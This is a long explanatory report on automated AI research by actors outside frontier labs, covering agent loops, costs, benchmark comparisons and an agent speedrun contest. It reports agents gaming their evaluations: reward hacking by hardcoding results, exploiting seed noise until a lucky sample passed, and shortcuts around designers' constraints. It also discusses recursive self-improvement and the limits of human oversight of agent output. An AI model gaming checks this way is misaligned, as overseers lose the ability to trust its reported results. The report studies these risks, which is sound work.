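# Dangerous automated research outside the frontier AI labs

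## What counts as dangerous automated research, and who is outside the frontier labs?

Automated AI research is the use of AI agents to improve AI systems by coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The frontier labs, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models on very large computing clusters, already do a great deal of it, and most writing about its dangers concerns them. But they also rent their models to the public, other developers give capable models away, and anyone with a credit card can rent a GPU (the kind of chip that AI models run on) by the hour. A startup, a university group or one person at home can therefore do the same kind of research on a much smaller scale. How far they can get, and whether the result could be dangerous, depends on the resources they can obtain and on how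 "dangerous" is defined.

### The basic terms

A language model turns text into more text. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, by running programs, editing files or searching the web. For example, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can take a codebase and a bug report, read the files, change them and run the tests. Agents rely on an *agent loop*, ordinary software that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back. (Papers also call this a "scaffold" or "harness".) In research, the actions are experiments. When announcing a cloud contract, Amazon (2026) said the startup Recursive runs a loop that proposes ideas, tests them, validates the results and uses them to choose the next experiment.

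Outsiders can get a model in one of two forms. An *API model* runs on its provider's servers, and customers pay per request. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way, so their makers can monitor requests, limit them or refuse a customer. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, because its maker has released its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. DeepSeek cannot see what users do with their copies or take them back.

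*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Training compute gives a rough idea of what a model cost and a rougher one of what it can do, and some laws use it to decide which developers have extra duties. It can mislead because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The startup Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's model took around half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost roughly $0.5 million to train.

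Definitions of automated AI research vary in breadth. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive from end to end. The definition that matters for small teams is narrower and covers only research in which agents do the work and people direct or check it. OpenAI's "automated research intern" fits this narrower definition. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company says it has met its goal of having such a system by September 2026, and that people direct its work on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher days. OpenAI wants a full AI researcher by March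 2028.

Much AI research is routine work, which helps explain why it is among the first jobs to be automated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, describes most of it as a grind for small efficiency gains, and much of that grind as software engineering. Rented models do software engineering well. The essay rates their ability to come up with interesting hypotheses much lower, so it is unclear how much an automated research loop could do for someone who has no good ideas of their own.

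### Two routes to harm

Automated research could be dangerous because it speeds up AI development, or because it produces knowledge that people can use to hurt others. These concerns often come up together, but the two kinds of research have different requirements, so a small team might be well equipped for one but unable to do the other.

The worry about acceleration is that AI systems will become more capable faster than anyone learns to make them safe. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a reason to expect this from automation in particular. Agents make the fastest progress where a program can grade their work, and much capability research can be graded this way, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, can't be, because nobody has a good score for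 "does not deceive". Automation should therefore advance capabilities, including the ability to mount cyberattacks, more than the means of controlling them. Lermen grants that parts of alignment research, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), do have some benchmarks.

In the extreme version, acceleration feeds on itself. This is *recursive self-improvement*: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Lermen writes it as a simple equation. Let C be the research ability of an automated researcher at time t, and suppose that it improves at a rate proportional to the ability it already has:

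dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

The result is exponential growth, but only if k stays constant. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if experiments have to wait for chips, k falls and growth slows. Lermen acknowledges that the model assumes no such bottlenecks. That assumption is debatable for a frontier lab and less plausible for a person with one GPU, whose experiments normally have to wait until it is free.

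AI is already speeding up AI research inside at least one frontier lab. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase.

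Governments and labs take automated AI research seriously because experts broadly agree that a runaway acceleration is possible and that preparation should start now. Toner and colleagues found this agreement even among experts who disagree sharply about how likely such an acceleration is. It would leave people with less understanding of the research and less time to react, and it could happen inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems were already in use.

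A small team could contribute to this by building a very strong system itself, which is expensive, or by finding a method that better-equipped developers then adopt, which may not be. An outsider's discovery can therefore speed up progress at the frontier even if the outsider never builds a frontier system. For example, Magic's training recipe would be worth far more to a lab with a hundred thousand chips than to Magic, if it is as efficient as the company reports, works at larger scale, and adds to the gains from the tricks the frontier labs already use.

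Automated research can produce harmful knowledge without advancing AI. Someone can use an agent loop to look for flaws in widely used software or ways to make a pathogen spread more easily, and a working result does damage whether or not the model behind it is the best available. Toner and colleagues name cyber offence and bioweapons among the abilities that advancing AI could put within reach of bad actors. An important difference for amateurs is that an agent can test a software attack on the same computer it used to write it, while biology eventually requires someone to experiment with physical materials through trial and error.

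The two routes also overlap. Lermen points out that dangerous abilities tend to come with useful ones, citing Anthropic's Mythos model, which is strong at both attacking and defending computer systems. A team that sets out to build a better programming model may end up with one that is also better at hacking.

Either kind of harm can come from bad intent or careless supervision. A criminal group might set agents to work on hospital software. A well-meaning student might set up an automated loop to improve a model's score on security tasks, leave it running over the weekend and publish the result without reading it closely. The tools make it easy to be careless. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that has built self-improving systems for two years, reports seeing modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in actual use, and agents that find shortcuts around their designers' constraints. People also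 tend to stop double-checking an automated process once the first few rounds look fine.

Even a diligent supervisor could not read everything their agents write. Lermen estimates that at a large lab, ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second on recent chips, would write around 10^12 tokens a day, while a thousand full-time researchers could read around 10^8 words. The agents would therefore write about ten thousand times more than the researchers could read. The ratio is the same for one person with ten agents. A hobbyist's agents will probably run more slowly, but at a tenth of the speed they would still write a thousand times more than their owner could read.

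### A ladder of actors

"Small team" here means any actor outside the frontier labs, and the phrase covers an enormous range. It helps to sort them by budget.

The smallest actors are individuals with one GPU, owned or rented, who can run an API model in a loop and train very small models. An academic group with a few thousand dollars of credits for model use and cloud computing can do the same many times and compare the results properly. A small startup might have from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. The training run that Magic prices at $0.5 million would fit that budget, though the price excludes the cost of discovering the recipe. The largest actors are startups with hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of these exist solely to automate AI research.

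Mirendil is the clearest case. Two former Anthropic researchers, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, founded it. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reported in June that the company had raised a $200 million seed round at a $1 billion valuation, with about 20 technical staff and no product. In November, Mirendil (2026) announced that it had raised another $1 billion, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new round valued the company at $5 billion.

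Mirendil says it aims to sell other organisations the kind of research automation that frontier labs build for their own use. A biology lab, for example, could then develop a drug-discovery model without hiring a machine-learning team. Anthropic has described recursive self-improvement as a potential danger. Mirendil's founders see it as the quickest way to speed up science and believe that people can supervise it, according to The Next Web. If the business works, it will also give the capability to customers with far less money than Mirendil has.

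Recursive has a similar profile and a more ambitious goal. It came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million, fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It plans to automate AI research first and then, The Decoder reports, apply the method to other sciences. It has since published record results on several benchmarks.

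Sakana AI is harder to place because it gave no budget when it set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. It said only that the lab's advances should compound on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". The company describes Japan's computing resources as large by global standards but modest next to those of the biggest cloud companies. That puts the lab well above any academic group and probably somewhere below Mirendil and Recursive. Sakana AI stands out for betting that self-improvement can work on modest compute if each experiment counts for more. If that is right, the company expects countries and institutions that could never compete on cluster size to build frontier-grade systems for their own needs. It presents this as a public good, but the risks would spread in the same way.

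The best-resourced groups outside the frontier labs are "low-resource" only in headcount. Recursive's contract with Amazon's cloud business is worth $410 million over several years, or more than $13 million of computing for each person it employed in May. In Amazon's press release, Recursive's chief executive says it works "at a scale very few teams in the world are capable of", and there is no reason to doubt this. Mirendil has a cloud agreement with Google worth over $100 million, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026). These companies are outside the frontier labs in the sense that they do not train the most capable models, but many of their people worked at frontier labs until recently. Mehta, for example, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research.

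A better test is what a particular result cost. In October, Mirendil released Mirendil-Base, a programming model that one researcher, working with agents, trained from scratch in three and a half months. Compute cost less than $10 million, including the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. In the company's comparison of five models, it came second at predicting code from seven outside repositories. A moderately funded startup could pay that much, but an academic group could not, since it would take two thousand grants of $5,000 to reach $10 million.

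### What a small team needs

Everyone on the ladder needs the same three inputs: a capable model, a loop around it, and compute for experiments.

The loop is software, and some of it is free. Sakana AI has released ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that improves programs by trial and selection, and which solved hard optimisation problems with only 150 attempts. A capable model is easy to rent, but the provider's terms commonly forbid customers from using it to build competing services. Downloading an open-weight model avoids those terms, though it is usually less capable. Differences in budget matter most for compute. The only sure way to test an idea about training is to train something, so agents that can write a hundred experiments overnight are not much help to someone whose GPU can run only three in that time.

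Skilled staff would once have been at the top of any such list. In *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, written for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reports Mirendil's argument that the bottleneck is moving from specialist labour to compute, data and the researcher's judgement. Mirendil sells research automation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its project does give the idea some support. Agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code, and the training data came from GitHub and public web pages, without licensed datasets or material generated by other models. However, the researcher still decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and some of the most experienced people in the field worked nearby. It is unclear how well a newcomer would do with the same agents and money.

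Who can do harm depends on which input is scarce. If it is compute, the danger stays with the handful of companies that have the most of it, and their cloud suppliers know who they are. If it is access to the best models, much depends on how well API providers monitor their customers. The scarce input may differ between the two kinds of harm. Speeding up AI development may take more experiments than most outsiders can afford, while finding a serious flaw in common software may take little more than a rented model and free software to run it in a loop.

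## How does an agent loop turn a rented model into a researcher, and how much does the loop add?

The loop is the cheapest of the three inputs and can be very short. The best-known example is autoresearch, which runs on a single GPU. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released it in March 2026. According to HackerNoon's *I Let Karpathy's Autoresearch Agent Run Overnight*, 60,000 people starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week.

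### One file, one score, five minutes

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the work among three files. Nobody changes prepare.py, which downloads the training text and contains the code that measures results. The agent edits train.py, a complete recipe for training a small language model, including the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the batch size. The user edits program.md, a page of instructions in plain English.

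To begin, the user opens a coding agent such as Claude Code in the project's folder, disables its permission checks so that it can work unattended, and tells it to read the instructions. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Make a change to train.py.
2. Train the small model for five minutes.
3. Measure the score.
4. Keep the change if the score improved. Otherwise restore the previous version.

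The rented model does everything else. It decides what to try, writes the code and reads the error messages. charleslow, a blogger who read the code, was surprised to find no sophisticated harness around the agent.

The score is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and the score measures how surprised it is by text that it did not train on. A token to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a token it thought had a one-in-two chance costs 1 bit and a one-in-eight token costs 3. Adding up these costs and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

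val_bpb = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text).

A lower score is better. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores 0.72 could in principle compress its validation text to 9 per cent of its size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens stops the agent from improving its score merely by cutting the text into smaller pieces.

The time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model learns more from each sentence but reads fewer sentences in five minutes, and the score shows which effect is larger. But, as Karpathy acknowledges, the agent finds the best recipe for one particular machine, so people with different GPUs cannot compare results. The limit also favours recipes that improve the model quickly at first. A commenter on Hacker News asked how anyone would notice a change that helps for five minutes and then stops the model from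 improving further.

### What a night costs

At five minutes per run, an agent can complete 12 runs an hour, or 96 during eight hours of sleep, which Karpathy rounds to 100. The actual number can be lower because the five minutes exclude startup and compilation, and the agent's reasoning between runs also takes time. HackerNoon's writer got a little over 40 experiments overnight.

The GPU is cheap to rent. An H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, cost about $3 an hour in spring 2026, according to *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the project from which autoresearch takes its training code. Eight hours therefore cost about $24, or about 25 cents per experiment if the agent completes 96. Spare capacity that the cloud company can reclaim at any moment costs about a third as much.

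The model calls are harder to price. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) recorded how many tokens agents used on similar work. The agents averaged between 0.8 and 5.3 million an hour, or roughly 6 to 42 million over a night. Prices per token differ more than tenfold between models, and providers discount text the model has already read, which is most of the text in a long loop. At an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the calls would add $6 to $42, bringing the cost of the whole night to between $30 and $70, and perhaps a few times that with one of the most expensive models. An individual can afford this every week, and a university group every night.

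### What the first runs found

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported the result that made autoresearch famous. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they cut its training time by 11 per cent.

Karpathy's own records support this. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long a machine with eight H100s takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. On 9 March 2026 the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 10.9 per cent. Karpathy credits every improvement in that version to a private version of autoresearch in his notes. The agent experimented only on a 12-layer model, but its changes also worked on a 24-layer one.

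The improvement is also too large to be luck. Training results vary randomly from run to run. When Karpathy ran the previous record's recipe seven times, three runs missed the GPT-2 threshold. Five runs of the agent's recipe averaged a higher score than the best of those seven, even though they trained on about 8 per cent less text.

The public version of autoresearch could fit at most 576 five-minute runs into 48 hours, so the private version probably had more hardware or shorter runs. If it used the eight-GPU machine on which Karpathy usually tests 12-layer models, the two days cost about $1,150 in GPU rent rather than $144. Five days before the agent's record, switching to a better training dataset, which a volunteer had suggested, cut training time by 27 per cent, more than twice the reduction from the agent's 20 changes.

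An ordinary overnight run produces smaller gains. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session on one H100 that improved val_bpb by 2.82 per cent. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which is routine tuning. But the agent also found that one group of parameters lacked regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting. Skilled maintainers had overlooked this omission for months.

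Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. AutoML systems also run many experiments and keep what works, but they choose what to try by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, usually from a set of options that a person has written. Karpathy replied that a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

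Karpathy conceded on Hacker News that without more specific instructions his agent falls back on something like tuning, and another commenter argued that a conventional optimiser would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. In the next round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. Training time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65, partly because the agent added two new architectural components, which a tuner could not have found by adjusting existing settings. Because the ideas came from a project Karpathy had pointed to, this round is better evidence that the agent can adapt other people's inventions than that it can invent.

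### Loops that remember more than one program

Autoresearch keeps only its best version so far. This is hill-climbing, and it gets stuck when every small change makes the result worse, even if a better recipe is a few changes away. More elaborate loops store many programs and use a rule to choose which one to work on next.

AIDE, the loop on which most later agents for machine-learning competitions build, arranges its programs in a tree. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, describe three operations. *Draft* writes a new program from scratch, *Debug* repairs one that crashed, and *Improve* makes a single change to one that works. The selection rule is simple:

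```
repeat until time runs out:
    if there are too few first drafts:
        Draft a new program
    else if a broken program is within its repair limit:
        Debug it
    else:
        Improve the working program with the best score
    run the new program and record its score
submit the program with the best validation score
```

Writing several drafts gives the search more than one starting point, and the repair limit stops the agent from spending too long on one bug. But AIDE always picks the current best program to improve, so it may never return to a promising program in second place.

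Evolutionary loops give such programs a chance. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of programs in separate populations, so that one early success cannot crowd out everything else. Each round goes like this:

1. Pick a parent program from the archive, favouring high scores but also variety.
2. Show the language model the parent, along with a few other programs for inspiration.
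3. Have the model write a change to the parent.
4. Run the result, score it and add it to the archive if it is good or different enough.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, also dates from 2025 and applies the same idea to the agents themselves. Its archive contains coding agents, and each new entry is an agent that has rewritten part of its own code. The language model underneath stays the same, so only the loop evolves. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

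w = s / (1 + n),

where s is its benchmark score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent with s = 0.6 and five offspring has a weight of 0.1. One with s = 0.3 and no offspring has a weight of 0.3, so it is three times as likely to get the next turn despite being worse. Any offspring that can still edit code enters the archive, because a poor agent may turn out to be the ancestor of a good one. The developers reported that this raised the score on a test of real software bugs from 20 to 50 per cent.

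Archives cost more because many runs go to programs that lead nowhere, and a small team has to pay for those runs even if the loop itself is free. Ko and colleagues tried to avoid some of this expense by training a small model to predict what a program would print, including its errors and its score, without running it. The predictions matched the real output for 78 per cent of new programs, and agents that used them to choose what to run scored up to 22 per cent better on average while spending less time on real runs. But they needed records of almost 500,000 program runs to train the model, and they tested it on the same 17 tasks that those records came from, so it is unclear whether it would help with a new task.

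### The same model in different loops

None of these successes shows how much the loop contributed. METR (2026) counts AlphaEvolve's faster GPU programs and autoresearch's gains as anecdotes about what agents contribute on their own, and a better model in a worse loop might have done as well. Measuring the loop's contribution requires an experiment that changes the loop and keeps the model the same.

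Moukpe and colleagues tested two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in two agent loops on 48 tasks. For each task, the agent received a published machine-learning paper with its code and data, and succeeded if it beat the paper's result. One loop was a standard design adapted from METR's. The other was the team's own, called ARG, which searches a tree of solutions, backtracks and analyses its failures. Each agent had four attempts per task, each lasting up to six hours on one H100 GPU.

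For GPT-5, ARG raised the share of successful attempts from 9.4 to 33.9 per cent. With two attempts of twelve hours, the share rose from 15.6 to 49.0 per cent. In the six-hour test, GPT-5 used slightly fewer tokens in ARG and finished sooner, so the gap is not explained by using more tokens or time.

Claude gained much less, going from 24.5 to 30.2 per cent in the six-hour test while using eight times as many tokens. In the twelve-hour test it did slightly worse in ARG than in the standard loop. GPT-5 did worse than Claude in the standard loop but better in ARG, so testing them in only one loop would have given a misleading idea of which model to rent.

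In the standard loop, the checks flagged between 9 and 48 per cent of attempts for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work, for example by writing the desired result directly into the code. They flagged none in ARG. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of ARG made the difference, and they warn against assuming that it would hold elsewhere. They also built ARG themselves, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks, and in six of the eight combinations of model, loop and time limit, the typical task showed no gain.

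Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a second comparison in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, using two small open-weight Qwen3 models. On MLE-bench-lite, a set of 22 old data-science competitions, they counted how often each model would have won a medal against the human entrants. On the 62 competitions of MLE-Dojo, they used a score based on the model's rank among human competitors. The loops were ReAct, which simply alternates between thinking and acting, AIRA, which runs a more elaborate search, and MLE-Agent, which is MLE-Dojo's own loop.

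| Test and loop | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench-lite, ReAct | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| MLE-bench-lite, AIDE | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| MLE-bench-lite, AIRA | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| MLE-Dojo, MLE-Agent | 9.6 | 29.1 |
| MLE-Dojo, AIDE | 37.7 | 26.0 |

Moving the smaller model from MLE-Agent to AIDE almost quadrupled its score, to 37.7, and put it ahead of a model with twice as many parameters. But the larger model did slightly worse after the same move, and AIRA was the worst loop for one model and the best for the other. The differences on MLE-bench-lite are uncertain because one competition is worth 4.5 percentage points, but the MLE-Dojo result is hard to dismiss as noise.

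A loop can also consist of rules for how to do research. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code to choose the best 10,000 of 665,000 training examples for a model that answers questions about images. In each of ten rounds, the agent could pick examples, train the model and look at its score. Given only a description of the task, the agent averaged 33.7 points, compared with 31.9 for a random choice and 37.1 for training on the whole pool. It mostly made small adjustments to whatever had worked first.

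When Kang and colleagues gave the agent a list of strategies or a set of summarised papers as optional advice, its plans became more varied, but its best scores did not improve. They then tried two sets of binding rules. The first required the agent to adapt and test a method from a published paper in every round. Its best session reached 34.9, beating a published selection method that used ten times as much data. The second required a written hypothesis, backed by evidence, before every change. This made the agent's notes look more like good science, but its average score fell to 32.9.

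Even the successful rules averaged only 34.0 over three sessions, 0.3 above the bare description. The sessions also varied a lot, so the rules are weaker evidence than that best session suggests. The rules seem to have made the agent take bigger risks, which is useful to someone who can run several sessions and keep the best.

The loop appears to matter less for the strongest models. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on MLE-bench-lite, both in its own loop and in a general coding agent (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex). For four of the strongest, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, scores in the two differed by at most one competition's worth of points. The choice of model made a far bigger difference, with medal rates in the same loop ranging from 37.9 per cent for a small open-weight model to 77.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds of loop leave the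 main decisions to the model, so this comparison does not rule out a larger benefit from structured search. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and a tripled success rate for an old model may not show how much a clever loop would add to the models people can rent now.

### Which gains carry over

A small team that improves a loop on one problem will want to use it on the next. Du and colleagues tested whether a loop tuned on some problems also helps on others, using AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They had various models write a loop for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and tune the loop on the 2025 problems. They then measured how well GPT-4.1-nano did in that loop on problems from other years.

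Without any help, GPT-4.1-nano solved 20.0 per cent of the problems from the other years. Asking it five times and taking the most common answer raised this to 24.8 per cent. A loop written by Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, reached 28.9 per cent on the problems used for tuning but only 23.3 per cent on the others, worse than the simple vote. MLExpert, the same Qwen model after extra training in machine-learning engineering, wrote a loop that reached 43.7 per cent. GLM-5.3, a larger model without that training, wrote one that reached 48.1 per cent.

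A good loop can therefore more than double what a weak model achieves, and the benefit can extend to new problems of the same kind. MLExpert's loop needed more than eight calls to GPT-4.1-nano per problem, but the extra calls do not fully explain the gain. An earlier version of MLExpert wrote a loop that reached 38.1 per cent with three and a half calls per problem, fewer than the simple vote used.

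Training the model itself seems to produce gains that carry over more widely, although this depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues trained their Qwen models by trial and error on hundreds of tiny artificial tasks, always in the ReAct loop. The trained 30B model scored 38.6 on MLE-Dojo in MLE-Agent, a loop it had never used, up from 29.1. In AIDE it rose only from 26.0 to 28.7, and the 14B model's score barely changed there. Imitation was much less reliable. A version of the 30B model trained to copy Claude's work on 60 tasks scored 7.3 in MLE-Agent and usually failed to submit a valid answer.

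MLExpert was trained by both methods, first on selected transcripts of larger models' work and then on the results of its own experiments. Its medal rate on MLE-bench-lite rose from 37.9 to 72.7 per cent. Most of the gain remained when the model ran in a different loop, Claude Code, where the rate rose from 42.4 to 69.7 per cent. MLExpert also improved at a different kind of work, ten research tasks based on papers from the Nature family of journals. It clearly beat the published result on five of them, while the original model did so on none.

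MLExpert scored 72.7 per cent on MLE-bench-lite, the same as GPT-5.5 in that loop. This does not show that MLExpert is as good a researcher as GPT-5.5, because MLE-bench-lite contains only the easier competitions from MLE-bench. But MLExpert was built from an open-weight model and did each task on a single GPU in at most twelve hours. A small team that could repeat the training would have a capable research agent on its own hardware, where no API provider could monitor it or cut it off.

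## What have small teams achieved on problems with a measurable score?

A research agent's usefulness to a small team is easiest to judge on a *scored task*, a research problem where a program can measure success. A popular choice is the nanoGPT speedrun, the contest from which Karpathy's agent borrowed ideas. Volunteers have competed for about two years to train a small language model as fast as possible, so an agent's results can be compared with a human record. A team needs only one machine to enter.

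### 153 runs at one contest

The most thorough public test so far is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, released in August 2026 by the GPU-rental startup Prime Intellect. It covers 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. The agents worked on the speedrun's optimizer track, where contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. In each step, the model reads a batch of text and the optimizer adjusts its parameters. Like val_bpb, the loss measures surprise, but per token and in natural logarithms. At 3.28, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 on average (geometric mean).

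Each run had its own machine with eight H200s, data-centre GPUs a little newer than the H100. The agent received the training script, a rulebook and a short message with instructions to keep beating its best result and never ask for input. It knew that a better recipe existed but not what it was, and it could not look it up because the sandbox could connect only to the model's API. The longest runs lasted more than eight days.

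Prime Intellect had learned from earlier experiments to be strict about what counts as a record. The same recipe ends at a slightly different loss each time, depending on the *seed*, a number that fixes random choices such as the model's initial parameters. Some agents had exploited this by adding samples until a lucky set passed the statistical test. Under the new rule, an agent must train its recipe on eight fixed seeds that it cannot change, and a locked program accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect puts the chance of passing on luck alone at roughly one in a thousand. If losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of eight runs has a standard deviation of σ/√8, and one in a thousand corresponds to 3.09 of those:

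3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141 ≈ 3.09 × σ/√8, which gives σ ≈ 0.0013.

Many useful changes improve the loss by less than that, so an agent that judges them by single runs will often be wrong.

The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps under this rule. The best human entry claims 2,600. Prime Intellect scored each agent by how much of that gap it closed:

share closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600).

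Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, so its share is 564/690, or 81.7 per cent. The table lists some of the best results for each model, with the agent's loop in brackets where a model appears twice.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
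| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Kimi Code) | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished only ten steps behind Claude Opus 5. That gap is too small to be meaningful, since two runs of the same model in the same loop ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. The 44-step difference between Kimi K3's two loops could also be chance. Fable 5's 194-step lead is too large to dismiss in this way, although Fable 5 had three times as long as Opus 5. When Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on every measure.

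These results are also the best of several attempts, so a single run would probably do worse. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one.

The human result is also uncertain. The 2,600-step recipe was still awaiting acceptance by the contest. The contest also credits the starting recipe with 3,250 steps, 40 fewer than it needed under Prime Intellect's rule. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps under that rule, Fable 5 would have closed 87 per cent of the gap.

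Fable 5's winning run used about 1,670 GPU-hours. Even at $3 an hour, the price of an H100 in the spring, renting the GPUs would cost about $5,000. Two failed first-day runs would add about $1,150, and model calls would add an unknown amount. A university group could pay for one such attempt, though not for 153. Some entrants use much less. Wang (2026), in *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research*, took a pipeline that had improved a 32-year-old bound in mathematics and applied it to the same track, using Claude Code and Codex with one or two machines of A40s, an older and weaker GPU.

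### Familiar ideas and careful experiments

Almost every model found the same winning ideas. The successful recipes changed how the optimizer scales its updates, limited the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the weights near the end of training. The models differed in how well they tested these ideas.

Weaker models abandoned a family of ideas after a bad result on one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation because of scaling bugs in its own code. Weaker models also discarded small gains that could not pass the eight-seed test individually but might have passed together.

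Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also retested earlier decisions, and so found gains that an agent that simply discards every failed change would have missed. After adding an improvement, they removed earlier ones one at a time to see which still helped, and Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalisation had made them useless. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had already given up tuning. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved it 31 steps.

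The handling of noise shows the difference. Prime Intellect's rulebook slightly overstated how much results vary between seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on the figure, and those runs are concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs it also found that the same recipe on the same seed still gives slightly different losses, because GPUs are not perfectly repeatable. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this out. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that has found it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect differences that would otherwise take several runs to see.

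Some agents saved GPU time by testing ideas in small simulations first. For instance, Muon, the optimizer in the starting recipe, includes a calculation that evens out the strength of an update across different directions. Kimi K3 searched for coefficients that would do this almost perfectly, and in the simulation they looked much better than the standard ones. In real training they gave a worse loss, 3.28895 against 3.28684 with the standard coefficients, so Kimi K3 dropped the idea.

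But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, because the models clearly understood the optimizers they were modifying. It could not tell whether the cause was the contest or a real limit of the models. It had cut off internet access partly because earlier agents seemed to fixate on other people's submissions. Working offline made the models slightly more creative, but the best techniques they used all resembled published methods, which may well have been in their training data.

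### What the public record is worth

Agents do much better when they can read the leaderboard, and nobody outside an experiment has to work offline. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an earlier experiment from May, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 worked on the same track for two weeks. They completed around 10,000 training runs, and both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps. Opus 4.7 set the record at 2,930. In the offline test three months later, GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234 steps.

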